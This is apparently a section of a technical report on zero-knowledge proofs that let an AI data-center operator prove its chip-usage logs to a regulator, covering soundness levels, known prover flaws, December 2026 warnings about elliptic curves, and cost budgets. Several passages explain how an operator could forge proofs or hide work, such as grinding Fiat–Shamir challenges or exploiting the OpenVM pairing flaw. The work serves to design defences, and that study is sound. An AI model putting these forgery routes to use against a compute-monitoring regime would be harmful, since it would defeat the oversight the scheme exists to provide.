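Developers can make almost any prover faster by weakening its security, so a regulator cannot judge benchmark speeds without knowing how hard it would be to forge a proof. The operator is the party with a reason to forge one, and it owns a great deal of computing power. The operator also needs to check that a fast proof does not leak the log, since the proof is meant to keep the log private.

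### What a bit of security is worth

Each extra bit of soundness doubles the number of attempts a forger needs, so 100 bits means about 2^100 attempts. Under the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the random numbers used to check the proof come from hashing the prover's own commitments, so a forger can keep changing a commitment until the numbers let a false statement pass. Each attempt takes at least one hash, and the table's figures are based on exactly one. The table compares a forger using 100,000 AI chips, each computing ten billion hashes a second, with one computing 10^21 hashes a second, roughly the rate of the whole Bitcoin network.

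| Security | 100,000 AI chips | 10^21 hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | 19 minutes | a millisecond |
| 80 bits | 38 years | 20 minutes |
| 100 bits | 40 million years | 40 years |
| 128 bits | 10^16 years | 11 billion years |

Eighty bits of security would probably stop a company from forging proofs with its own chips. But under a treaty the operator may be a state, and eighty bits might not stop a state with purpose-built hardware.

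A regulator could instead supply the random numbers itself. A cheating operator would then get one attempt per conversation, and even 40 bits of security would leave it a one-in-a-trillion chance of forging a proof. But a treaty partner that took no part in the conversation would have no reason to believe the result.

### Proved and conjectured soundness

Many hash-based systems reach their advertised security only if an unproved conjecture holds. In a STARK, the prover expands each column into a longer list, and the verifier spot-checks that list. If the list is twice as long as the column, then under the strongest conjecture a false list survives each check with probability 1/2, so each check adds one bit of security. The standard proofs guarantee only a probability of about 0.71, the square root of 1/2, so each check adds half a bit. Reaching 128 bits takes 128 checks with the conjecture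 and 256 without it. *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* used 256, so its speeds already account for the extra checks.

The conjecture concerns the step where the prover merges many columns into one using random multipliers. If one column is far from any valid list, the merged column should almost always be far from valid too, because otherwise merging would hide the error. Researchers had proved this up to a certain distance, and many developers assumed it held up to the largest distance possible. In November 2025, Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen, and separately Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart, disproved the strongest versions of this assumption.

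Their counterexamples apply close to the maximum distance, so they don't reduce every system's security to the proved figure. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed* describes three ranges of settings: definitely safe, safe if a conjecture holds, and definitely unsafe. Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, warns that a system advertised at 100 bits might have only 80. That would cut the time the faster attacker in the table needs from 40 years to 20 minutes.

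Proved security requires either larger proofs or more work from the prover. Suppose the list has 2^25 entries and FRI halves it in every round. One spot check opens a Merkle path in each round, which takes 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 hashes, or about 10 kilobytes, so 128 checks take 1.3 megabytes and 256 take 2.7. Real systems share hashes between paths and shrink the list faster, but the size still grows with the number of checks. If the prover makes the list four times as long as the column instead of twice, each check provides a full bit of proved security and 128 checks are enough, but the prover has to transform and hash twice as much data.

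Grinding adds security with less overhead than extra checks. Before learning which positions to open, the prover must find a number that, hashed together with the proof so far, gives an output starting with 20 zero bits. An honest prover does this once, which takes about a million hashes. A forger must repeat this for every attempt, so grinding adds 20 bits of security and replaces 40 of the half-bit checks.

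Extra spot checks can't fix a field that is too small. Provers with 31-bit elements usually draw their random numbers from a larger field, built by grouping elements. With four elements per group, that field has about 2^124 members, and testing a billion-row table at one random point has about a 1 in 2^94 chance of missing an error. Grouping six elements lowers that chance to about 1 in 2^156, but each multiplication in the larger field takes more work. The weakest part limits the soundness of the whole system, so a regulator needs the error probability for every part.

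### Ethereum's three deadlines

The Ethereum Foundation has set a schedule for this. Kadianakis lists three milestones for zkVM teams. The first involves *soundcalc*, a tool that estimates a system's security from its settings and the latest mathematical results.

| Original deadline | Provable security | Largest final proof | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | no minimum | no limit | all circuits entered in *soundcalc* |
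| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | a description of the recursion and a sketch of why it is sound |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | a formal argument that the recursion is sound |

The Ethereum Foundation's *cryptography research update* moved the last deadline to early December 2026 to leave time for review before the holidays. The Foundation also asked for a written sketch by December 1 of why each zkVM is an argument of knowledge, meaning it has the knowledge soundness that a log proof needs. The tool now covers lookups too.

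OpenVM 2.0 Beta meets the second milestone's numerical targets, with 100 bits of provable security and proofs under 300 kilobytes. Its proofs are also small enough for the third milestone, but its security is 28 bits short of the required 128. Lattice Jolt's designers aim for 128 bits, but that figure is a design target, not a *soundcalc* result. CryptoSlate questioned whether all the major teams would reach both security levels on time without exceeding the size limits.

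Those limits exist because Ethereum has to send each proof across its network within seconds. A log prover doesn't have these limits, so it can reach 128 bits of security by adding spot checks, which barely changes its speed.

### Flaws in the software

*soundcalc* evaluates a system's design and settings, so a prover can pass with 128 bits of security and still contain a bug that lets anyone forge a proof in seconds. The bug is usually a missing equation. Ordinary testing rarely catches this, because an honest prover fills in the table correctly whether or not an equation forces it to.

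In 2025, RISC Zero disclosed a gap of this kind in three early releases of version 2 of its zkVM. When an instruction read two registers, a malicious prover could make it use the same value for both. If a log check subtracted one counter reading from another, the prover could make the result zero, so the chip would appear to have done no work.

A critical flaw found in OpenVM in 2026 was in a library that programs call, not in the proving system itself. The library checks pairings, which are equations between points on elliptic curves. Programs need these checks to verify Groth16 proofs and some kinds of signature. To save computation, the library accepts a correction factor from the prover, which must come from a restricted set of numbers. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) explains that the library didn't properly check this restriction, so a malicious prover could make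 any false equation balance. This was like testing whether 3 × 4 equals 10 after letting the prover multiply one side by any number. OpenVM's developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-46669, in version 1.6.0.

A log check that only hashes records with SHA-256 would have been safe from the flaw. BLS signatures let an operator combine 100,000 signatures into one and check them all with a single pairing equation, which would save a lot of proving. But if the chips had used them, the operator could have exploited the flaw to forge every signature at once.

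Chaliasos and Pham used zkao, an AI auditing system, to find the problem after nine and a half hours of scanning, and people then confirmed it. Their earlier scans with general-purpose models had produced several findings that the models rated critical or high, but none was exploitable. They think a zkVM is hard to audit because two modules that are secure separately can be insecure together. The same project (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026, *AI meets Cryptography 1*) found seven bugs in a cryptography library from the internet company Cloudflare. An AI company has tools at least as good for this kind of search, and if it operates the data center, it has a reason to keep its findings secret.

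### When a prover can predict the random numbers

The Fiat–Shamir heuristic can fail too. *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack on a standard use of it with GKR, a protocol based on sum-check. The GKR verifier tests the program's output at one random point, which is derived from a hash of the prover's commitments. The attack uses a program that computes this hash as it runs, so a false output can be made to match the correct one at that point. The attack works whatever hash function the protocol uses.

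The attack works only if the attacker chooses the program, which is a good reason for the regulator to write the log check itself. The regulator should also insist that the random numbers depend on the program's identity and all its public inputs.

A more ordinary mistake is to leave a value out of the hash. For example, if a developer implementing Nova left out the commitment to the cross term, any prover would know r before choosing that commitment and could fold in false statements.

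### Audits, formal verification and a second prover

An audit applies to one version of the code, and the fastest provers change every few months. Proving logs doesn't require the speed of the newest provers, so a regulator can insist on an older release that several teams have examined. The regulator also has to stop accepting proofs from a release once someone finds a flaw in it, because the old verifier will still mark them as valid.

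In formal verification, engineers write a precise definition of what each instruction should do, and a computer checks a proof that the circuit allows nothing else. This can rule out missing equations, but only in the parts that the definition covers. Kadianakis argues that zkVMs are hard to secure while their designs keep changing, and wants the designs to settle by the end of 2026 so that teams can verify the critical parts.

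Until then, a regulator could require two proofs of each day's total from unrelated zkVMs, and accept the total only if both are valid. A forger would then need a flaw in both systems. The Ethereum Foundation's *zkevm security overview* favors this kind of diversity and warns of the risk if every zkVM in use relied on one library to construct its proofs. The proving work would roughly double, which for the reference workload means a few more graphics cards. The second proof would also add another way for the log to leak, since the records stay private only if both systems hide them.

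### Forgeries leave no trace

People would probably notice a forged proof on Ethereum, because a forger could use it to create tokens from nothing or steal funds, among other things Kadianakis lists. A forged proof that a data center stayed below its limit has no visible effect. Examining the proof afterwards doesn't help, because a forgery satisfies the same equations as a genuine proof. A genuine zero-knowledge proof also contains no information about the records, so an investigator can't identify a forgery by checking for that information.

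If developers disclose a flaw in the proof software, the regulator can ask an operator that kept its logs to prove the affected days again with a corrected version, using the roots the operator published at the time. An honest operator can do this, but one that forged the original proof would need a different log with the same root, which nobody can feasibly find. A prover that works 48 times faster than the log grows, as BinarySpartan does for the hashing, could redo a year in about eight days. For this to work, the operator has to keep the random secrets along with the records, and the rules have to treat a lost log as seriously as a failed proof.

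This works only if the commitment is still secure after the proof system has failed, as a SHA-256 root would be. If the proof system failed because its elliptic curve was broken, the operator could open an old commitment based on that curve, like those in PoneglyphDB and Proof of SQL, to a new log.

### Which systems hide the log

Because many fast provers don't provide zero knowledge, an operator has to check each system for it.

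| System | Does it hide the records? |
|---|---|
| RISC Zero | yes, according to An and colleagues |
| ZEE200, ProveKit, Ligetron | yes |
| PoneglyphDB | yes |
| ZKSQL | yes, and it also hides how many records pass a filter |
| Nova | only in the final proof |
| Lattice Jolt | not yet |
| OpenVM, SP1, Airbender | the Ethereum tests use public data, so they don't show whether the records would stay private |

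The toy log shows how a proof without this protection leaks. Its work column was the polynomial W(x), and the prover opened it at x = 10 to give 625. Writing a, b and c for the three work values, this tells the verifier that

28a − 63b + 36c = 625

A verifier who already knew two of the records could calculate the third, and one who had guessed the whole log could confirm the guess. The sum-check example leaks more directly, because the prover's first message contains the sums of the two halves of the column, 65 and 30. For a real log sorted by time, those sums would be the total work in each half of the period.

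Hiding the private data usually adds little to the prover's work. To disguise the opened values, the prover needs at least as many random rows as there are openings, so a few hundred would be enough for a proof with 256 spot checks. That is negligible in a table of millions of rows, unless the extra rows push the table past a power of two and the prover has to double the table's size. Sum-check provers can mask their messages with a small random polynomial.

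An operator can also add zero knowledge only at the last step. It makes all the batch proofs with a fast system without zero knowledge and keeps them inside the data center. Then it makes one outer zero-knowledge proof that the batch proofs are valid, and sends only that. In principle, an operator could use Lattice Jolt this way before its developers add zero knowledge, but somebody would have to build the outer proof.

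A zero-knowledge proof hides the records from the verifier but not from whoever runs the prover. An operator that rented graphics cards on an open marketplace to run the prover would expose its log to the owners of those machines.

### What outputs, sizes and timing reveal

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof comes with public information. In An and colleagues' system, the length of the output revealed the number of records. If every chip writes one record a minute, observers can also work out how many chips there are. To hide the size of its fleet, an operator could pad every batch with blank records to an agreed maximum.

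The regulator's choice of questions can also expose private information. If a regulator asks for the total over all chips and then for the total over all but one, it can subtract to find the work done by the excluded chip. Even if the operator proves only that the total is below a limit, a regulator that could keep choosing new limits could find the total by halving the range each time. For a total of up to 10^26 operations, 37 answers would be enough to find it to within 10^15 operations. Both sides should agree on the questions before the log starts.

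When a system splits a run into segments, the number of segments can show how long the program ran. The proof's size can show this too, unless the operator joins the segments into one proof. Proving time can also leak information about the data. In 2020, Florian Tramèr, Dan Boneh and Kenneth Paterson showed that the time needed to make a proof in the cryptocurrency Zcash depended partly on the secret amount being sent. Provers often handle zeros and small numbers faster, and an idle chip's record contains many of them. If the operator sends each day's proof at a fixed hour, the verifier can't see when the prover finished.

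### The warnings of December 2026

A monitoring agreement could run for decades, so the mathematics behind its proofs has to stay secure that long. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, said in a joint statement with two other federal cybersecurity offices that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use." They added that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

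They did not name the algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that they also did not say how much security the algorithms had lost or what an attack would cost. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did not name any algorithms in a later statement either, and cites a Reuters report that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' research on the subject.

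Most outside analysis therefore relies on a list in separate NSA guidance, which told operators of national security systems to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved set. The list includes pairing-based cryptography and every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack works on ordinary computers.

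Others read the same list more cautiously. Hurst notes that earlier NSA guidance already called for P-384, so the agency would have listed it with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA normally recommends one algorithm from each family, so leaving one out doesn't mean it is insecure. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

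Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports hearing from a reliable source that P-256, a very common curve, was broken. He cautions that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack a working system. Cook (2026), in *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, mentions a more specific rumor that a curve over an n-bit field might have n/3 bits of security instead of n/2. A 256-bit curve would have about 85 bits instead of 128. At 10^21 steps a second, 2^85 steps take about 11 hours, although a step on a curve takes far longer than a hash.

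The most important warning for proofs came on December 6, when Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation wrote that BN254, a pairing curve used by many zero-knowledge applications, "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers." They urged users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the source of cryptocurrency payments, to withdraw their money. According to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026), Drake said that well-resourced attackers could carry out an attack and that a single forged proof could empty the service. Nobody has published such an attack. Abrams's *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026) reports that the Foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe.

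### Elliptic curves, hashes and lattices

An operator could be using BN254 without realizing it. Hash-based proofs are often hundreds of kilobytes long, so many zkVMs offer to wrap them in a Groth16 proof that a blockchain can check with little computation. The wrapper proves that a valid hash-based proof exists, and the verifier checks only the wrapper. A forger who can break BN254 can therefore write a false wrapper with no inner proof, even if the inner system is quantum-resistant. The router-log proof that An and colleagues made with RISC Zero was 256 bytes, the size of a Groth16 proof on BN254. A regulator does not need a proof that small and can ask for the hash-based one.

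Someone who broke the elliptic curve used by Groth16 could forge new proofs, but could not recover old logs from existing proofs. The prover mixes random numbers into each proof in a way that even unlimited computing power can't undo. A proof is still good evidence if the regulator can show it received the proof before anyone could attack the curve.

The chips' signatures are more exposed, because most devices sign with elliptic curves. If the operator could compute a chip's private key from its public key, it could sign any record. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that a US executive order requires the most important federal systems to move to quantum-resistant signatures by 2031, and chips installed today may still be running then. Hurst suggests asking vendors to demonstrate how they would change a device's algorithm, since some vendors may have to replace the board.

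Lattice-based proofs resist quantum computers as far as anyone knows, but researchers have studied the underlying problems for less time. On November 30, Anthropic published results on structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes arithmetic fast. Matishak and Martin report that the company saw no practical consequences for current systems but said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices." NIST (2026) assessed the research and remains confident in its own post-quantum standards, some of which use such lattices. That assessment doesn't cover proof systems, which use different constructions and settings. LatticeFold also relies on structured lattices, while Lova was designed to avoid them but gives up some speed.

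| Proof family | Security depends on | Quantum computers | After the 2026 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve | hardness of problems on curves | would break it | avoid BN254, and treat other 256-bit curves as doubtful |
| Hash-based | the hash function, plus a conjecture in some systems | no known break | not on the NSA's list |
| Lattice-based | hardness of lattice problems | no known break | no practical attack, but less confidence in structured lattices |

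Hash-based proofs currently look like the safest choice for a log that must stay verifiable for many years. If the prover uses SHA-256 throughout, its proofs depend on the same function that already secures the log's contents against changes, so the operator and the regulator make one fewer assumption.

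## A worked budget for a data center of 100,000 chips

Depending mainly on the design, proving a day of the reference log could take one laptop half an hour or keep 2,900 servers running around the clock. These budgets are extrapolations. An and colleagues proved totals over 3,000 router records, and a day of the reference log has 48,000 times as many.

### Four designs

The cheapest design is a purpose-built circuit for chips that hash their records with Poseidon2. The regulator checks the chips' signatures outside the proof. The next two designs use a zkVM and check signatures inside the proof. One checks a single signature per chip per day, and the other checks one per record. The last design runs enough copies of An and colleagues' prototype to keep up.

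| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Records a day | 144 million | assumed |
| Hashes per record, purpose-built circuit | 2 | assumed |
| Algebraic hashes proved on a laptop | 600,000 a second | measured by StarkWare |
| zkVM cycles per record, daily signatures | 10,000 | assumed |
| zkVM cycles per record, every record signed | 200,000 | assumed |
| zkVM speed on one RTX 5090 | 19.4 million cycles a second | measured by Sun on CoreMark |
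| Price of an RTX 5090 | $0.51 an hour | derived from Sun's cost per block |
| Router prototype | 1.74 seconds per record | measured on 3,000 records |

These inputs give a first estimate for each design:

- **Purpose-built circuit:** 288 million hashes at 600,000 a second take 480 seconds, or eight minutes.
- **zkVM, daily signatures:** 1.44 trillion cycles take about 21 GPU-hours and cost about $11.
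- **zkVM, every record signed:** 28.8 trillion cycles take 412 GPU-hours, which is 17 cards running all day, and cost about $210.
- **Router prototype:** 250 million server-seconds of work need 2,900 servers.

The estimate of eight minutes is too low, because a 128-byte record and its secret don't fit into one run of Poseidon2. Each record needs about seven runs, including the one that joins it to the Merkle tree. That makes a billion runs a day, which take 28 minutes at StarkWare's rate. At the rates *Benchmark Hash in SNARK* measured on a desktop, they would take 20 to 37 minutes. Range checks add about ten lookups per record but take very little time.

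The operator gains almost nothing by putting Poseidon2 on the chips. At BinarySpartan's measured rate for SHA-256, processing the same day's records would take 30 minutes, also on a laptop.

### Replacing the assumed cycle counts

The figure of 10,000 cycles per record is a guess, but developers have measured most of the steps in it. RISC Zero's *Guest Optimization Guide* lists 68 cycles for each 64-byte block hashed with the SHA-256 precompile, plus 6 to start each hash. It also lists the cycles needed to read data and to move it in and out of the zkVM's memory pages, which the prover has to authenticate with hashes.

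| Step for one record | Cycles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the record and join it to the tree | 352 | derived from measured costs |
| Read the record and its secret, 160 bytes | 41 | derived from measured costs |
| Move the data in and out of memory pages | up to 432 | derived from measured costs |
| Check the counters and add up the work | 175 | assumed |
| Total | about 1,000 | |

A well-written program would therefore need about a tenth of the assumed cycles, but a carelessly written one could easily need all of them. In RISC Zero, reading a 32-bit number takes 12 cycles instead of one if its address isn't a multiple of four bytes, and a floating-point operation takes 60 to 140 cycles.

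Without the precompile, hashing would take far more cycles. Bitwise operations and right shifts take two cycles each in RISC Zero, so one SHA-256 compression would take about 5,500 cycles and a record's five compressions about 27,000.

The proving time is less certain than the cycle count. At OpenVM's CoreMark speed, 144 billion cycles take about two hours on one RTX 5090. But the cycle count comes from RISC Zero, which ran at only 780,000 cycles a second on an L40S in Defenwcyke's Bitcoin test. At that speed, the same work takes 51 hours.

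The daily signatures widen the range a little. *Add septic curve precompiles* (sameepsi, 2026), a proposed change to SP1, reports 151,237 cycles for one signature check on the common curve P-256. At OpenVM's speed, 100,000 of these checks take about 13 minutes. Defenwcyke's faster signature library would need 13 to 16 hours for them on an L40S.

With daily signatures, the zkVM needs between 2 and 67 GPU-hours a day for records and signatures combined. The original estimate of 21 falls inside that range, so it is still reasonable for planning.

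### A signature on every record

This is the least certain part of the budget. sameepsi, who works on the exchange KalqiX, compared several signature schemes. KalqiX has to check 2,000 signed orders in each proof. The table adds 1,000 cycles for the rest of the work on each record and uses OpenVM's speed.

| Signature scheme | Cycles per check in SP1 | RTX 5090s for the reference log |
|---|---|---|
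| secp256k1, in a batch of 2,000 | 54,446 | 4.8 |
| secp256k1, one at a time | 74,515 | 6.5 |
| Ed25519 | 124,975 | 10.8 |
| P-256 | 151,237 | 13.1 |

All four are below the assumed 200,000 cycles. The choice of library also affects speed. Succinct's *Cryptographic Acceleration* recommends one Ed25519 library over another because it is generally twice as fast in SP1.

However, these counts probably understate the proving time, because precompiles do much of the computation. For example, sameepsi's proposal adds signatures on a curve that SP1 already uses internally, whose arithmetic suits the prover's field. This cuts the cycles per check to 5,163, less than a tenth of the count for batched secp256k1, but SP1's "gas", which measures the size of the tables to be proved, falls only 4.5-fold.

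Nobody could use that scheme yet, because although the zkVM can run the new instructions, sameepsi hasn't written the equations that would prove them. The curve also has a group order of only 217 bits, which would be a strange choice for a new chip after the warnings of December 2026.

Tests that timed whole signature proofs point to much more hardware. Defenwcyke's faster library took roughly half a second per input, so checking 144 million signatures a day would take about 750 to 950 L40S cards. PSE measured Miden at 346 milliseconds per signature on an Apple M1, and at that rate the same load would take about 580 M1 computers.

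RISC Zero's cycle counts are also higher. In *Execution Proof Performance Report*, a program that recovered a signature and checked a curve point took 1.06 million cycles, and removing those steps reduced the count to 285,000. The difference of about 775,000 cycles is about five times SP1's count for P-256.

So a signature on every record might take five modern cards or nearly a thousand older ones. An operator should time a few thousand real signatures on its chosen zkVM before agreeing to this design.

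### Why the estimates are so far apart

The router prototype needs about 150,000 times as many machines as the purpose-built circuit. Nearly all of that difference comes from how fast each proves hashes. An and colleagues' server proved about 6.7 hashes a second, while StarkWare's laptop proved 600,000, or 90,000 times as many. The prototype also used about 12 hashes per record instead of seven, because it updated a standing tree.

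The comparison puts the prototype at a slight disadvantage because it proved SHA-256 without a GPU and also merged the traffic records. Using fresh trees and GPUs might reduce the 2,900 servers to about 50. The prototype's proofs cover only the merging, so one query a day over the merged log would need another 530 servers at the measured rate of 16 minutes for 3,000 records.

Signature checks account for almost all of the gap between the two zkVM designs. Checking one signature takes 50 to 150 times as many cycles as everything else the program does with a record.

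### Changing the record rate, the program or the hash

The table gives the GPU time needed to prove one day's log at 19.4 million cycles a second, for different programs and record rates.

| Cycles per record | One record an hour | One a minute | One a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, SHA-256 precompile | 2 minutes | 2.1 hours | 124 hours |
| 10,000, planning figure | 21 minutes | 21 hours | 1,240 hours |
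| 28,000, SHA-256 in ordinary instructions | 58 minutes | 58 hours | 3,500 hours |
| 55,000, secp256k1 signature on every record | 1.9 hours | 113 hours | 6,800 hours |
| 152,000, P-256 signature on every record | 5.2 hours | 313 hours | 18,800 hours |

Proving a record from every chip every second takes more than a hundred cards, even at OpenVM's speed, if the chips sign every record or the zkVM has no SHA-256 precompile. Signing every record with P-256 would take about 780 cards and cost $9,600 a day. Signing once per chip per day would reduce this to about five cards if each record takes 1,000 cycles, or 52 if each takes 10,000.

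The choice of hash function can rule out an otherwise excellent zkVM. Airbender proved Ethereum blocks on a single GPU, but Matter Labs' *Using Crypto on Guest and Host* lists SHA-256 among the functions that Airbender runs only in software, so they take more computation to prove.

Once a precompile handles SHA-256, hashing takes about a third of the cycles, so hashing each chip's whole day as one long message would only reduce the total from 1,000 cycles per record to about 800. In the purpose-built circuit, where hashing is nearly all the work, the same change would cut BinarySpartan's time from 30 minutes to 12.

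### The largest published proofs over logs

Published proofs over logs like these are small. One covered the 3,000 router records, which carried no signatures. Defenwcyke proved the 8,006 inputs of one Bitcoin block, most of which involved signatures, but Bitcoin's records are public.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) comes closest to AI usage logs. It tested proofs over billing records for 1,024 calls to a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each call, a Groth16 circuit checks a Poseidon commitment to the usage figures, the arithmetic of the charge, and a hash that ties the charge to the request. Making and verifying one proof took about 0.15 seconds. Proving every record in the reference log separately would keep about 260 CPU workers busy. Postponing the proofs until an audit made the service respond faster, but the total work for a request with eight calls was almost the same, at 1.34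 seconds compared with 1.32 without the delay.

The cryptocurrency exchange Lighter has proved far more records than any of these. It runs its trades off Ethereum and proves on Ethereum that it followed the rules. L2BEAT's *Lighter*, a profile on a site that tracks such systems, lists 167.5 million operations in one day in the spring of 2026, more than the 144 million records in the reference workload. L2BEAT's *Activity* gives 8.89 billion operations for the 30 days to December 8, 2025, or about 296 million a day. By the end of June 2026, the rate had dropped to 89.6 million a day, according to L2BEAT.

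Lighter uses purpose-built circuits rather than a zkVM. zkSecurity, which audited them in August 2025, found that each circuit handled a batch of six transactions and further circuits joined the batches recursively. Many machines can prove batches in parallel. Lighter's *Technical Architecture* describes combining hundreds of thousands of proofs into one. Each operation can involve matching an order against the best offer and updating several Merkle trees, which is harder than adding a counter reading to a total.

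This is strong evidence that a company can prove well over a hundred million records a day, day after day, but weaker evidence about private, signed logs. Some of Lighter's transactions are internal steps that no user signed, such as a forced sale or the continuation of a partly filled order, so the number of operations isn't the number of signatures. Users can sign the rest with a curve called ECgFp5, which was designed for this kind of prover but which chips sold today are unlikely to support.

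Lighter also publishes the changes to its accounts, so its proofs don't have to hide them. L2BEAT notes that Lighter's final proof uses the BN254 curve, which the Ethereum Foundation's researchers now call insecure. The published figures don't include the cost of proving, because the $641 a day that L2BEAT lists covers only the fees Lighter pays to Ethereum.

### Joining, privacy and spare capacity

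The first estimate of 21 GPU-hours for the zkVM with daily signatures covers only the batch proofs. A complete system needs several times as much.

| Item | GPU-hours a day | Running total | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prove the records and daily signatures | 21 | 21 | assumed cycle count |
| Join 288 batches | 23 | 44 | derived from Defenwcyke's joins |
| Make an outer zero-knowledge proof | 1 | 45 | assumed |
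| Repeat everything on an unrelated zkVM | 45 | 90 | assumed to cost the same |
| Double the capacity to allow for outages | 90 | 180 | assumed |

The total is 7.5 cards, so the operator would need eight. Joining would probably take less time on newer software. The operator could also lengthen each batch to half an hour, which would cut the number of joins from 288 to 48, although each batch would need six times as much data.

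Doubling the capacity helps a prover catch up after an outage. Lighter normally submits a proof every 3 minutes and 41 seconds, yet L2BEAT recorded a gap of 4 hours and 14 minutes on October 20, 2026. Lighter replaced its verifier that morning, so an upgrade may have caused the gap. A log prover with 25% spare capacity would need 17 hours to clear a backlog of that length, while one with twice the capacity it normally needs would take just over four.

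At a marketplace rental price of $0.51 an hour per card, eight cards cost $98 a day, or about $36,000 a year. The operator would use its own cards, so the actual cost would depend on what it paid for the hardware and power.

In the purpose-built circuit, linking the batches also requires hashing every chip's latest reading, which adds nearly a third to the hashing and raises the time from 30 minutes to about 40. If the regulator wanted the proof to include the daily signatures, they would take far longer than the records, almost ten hours with Miden on an M1.

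### Storage, engineers and auditors

The operator has to keep every record and its 32-byte secret in case a regulator asks for a new proof. Together they take up 23 gigabytes a day, or 8.4 terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing three copies of one year's log would cost about $6,000 a year. The cost rises with each additional year of logs that the rules require the operator to keep.

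People cost much more, although a first version can be quick to build. *Optimizing ECDSA Signature Verification*, by Marsh, describes how a team at Sei Labs, a blockchain developer, built a zkVM program within hours that proved a signature check in a few seconds. This was too slow for Sei's blockchain, and the team judged that its own circuits would be complex to write and debug. It found an existing design that took about 200 milliseconds instead of one second, but then set the project aside because ordinary code improvements had solved the problem.

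A log prover has to keep working for years after the prototype. The budget below assumes two engineers to handle late records, crashed machines, new chip models and zkVM updates.

Lighter's audit, which took two consultants three weeks, gives an idea of the work involved in checking circuits. The consultants found the code well tested but the documentation out of date. They also warned that a circuit might skip important checks if it treats an entry as empty after checking only some of its fields. A log prover that pads its batches with blank records to hide the size of the fleet could make the same mistake by counting any record without a chip identifier as padding, which would let an operator hide real work in such records.

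Frequent updates would require more audits. L2BEAT recorded four new Lighter verifiers in October 2026. A chip-log rule should change far less often, so the budget covers two audits a year, each the size of Lighter's, at an assumed $25,000 per consultant per week.

| Item | Cost a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Eight graphics cards | $36,000 | derived |
| Storage, three copies of one year's log | $6,000 | price assumed |
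| Two engineers | $600,000 | assumed |
| Two audits | $300,000 | size from zkSecurity, price assumed |
| Total | about $940,000 | |

The graphics cards make up less than 4% of the total. If proving cost ten times as much as estimated, the total would rise by only about a third.

### Share of the data center's costs

At an assumed $2 an hour for each AI chip, 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day, or $1.75 billion a year. The table compares this with the cost of proving, excluding staff and audits, at assumed prices of $1 an hour for an L40S and 50 cents an hour for a 16-core server.

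| Design | Hardware | Cost a day | Share of chip costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built circuit | one laptop | negligible | negligible |
| zkVM, daily signatures, with all overheads | 8 RTX 5090s | $98 | 0.002% |
| zkVM, every record signed, low estimate | 13 RTX 5090s | $160 | 0.003% |
| zkVM, every record signed, high estimate | 950 L40Ss | $23,000 | 0.5% |
| Router prototype | 2,900 servers | $35,000 | 0.7% |

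Even the router prototype would cost less than 1% of what the chips cost, which a large AI company could afford. But building it would be wasteful, because a handful of graphics cards could replace its 2,900 servers. The zkVM with daily signatures would need eight cards for all 100,000 chips. At 575 watts each, the cards would draw less than 5 kilowatts, while the whole site would draw about 100 megawatts, assuming one kilowatt per chip.

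The zkVM with daily signatures comes to about 0.05% of chip costs, including engineers, audits and storage. The share is much larger at smaller sites, because a small operator needs the same program and audits. For 1,000 chips, the two engineers and two audits alone would come to about 5% of chip costs. A regulator could spare small operators this expense by paying for one program and its audits and letting every operator use it.

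## Cheaper checks on the log and proofs of the computation itself

At a large site, proving the whole log costs about 0.05% as much as the chips, so a cheaper check can't save much money. To be worth using, it would have to be simpler or available sooner. An operator could also spend far more to prove the AI computation itself, which would answer questions that can't be answered from a log.

### Drawing records at random

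The operator can open a few records instead of proving something about every one. After the operator publishes the day's roots, the verifier picks records at random, and the operator hands over each one with its secret and its Merkle path. If 1% of the records are false and the verifier can recognize a false one, the chance that n draws miss them all is 0.99^n. This falls below 1% at n = 459, whether the log has a million records or a billion.

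| Share of records that are false | Draws needed to find one with 99% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |
| a single record out of 144 million | 143 million |

The 459 records and their paths take about 320 kilobytes, and a laptop can check them in a fraction of a second. If the operator doesn't want to reveal even those records, it can prove in zero knowledge that they follow the rules. That takes about 17,000 SHA-256 compressions, compared with 720 million for the whole day.

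The verifier must choose the records itself, after the operator has committed to the log. If the two sides instead derived the choice from a hash of the root, as in the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, the operator could change one record's secret and recompute the root until the sample contained no false records. For a log with 1% false records, a sample of 459 has about a 1% chance of missing them all, so this would take about 100 tries on average.

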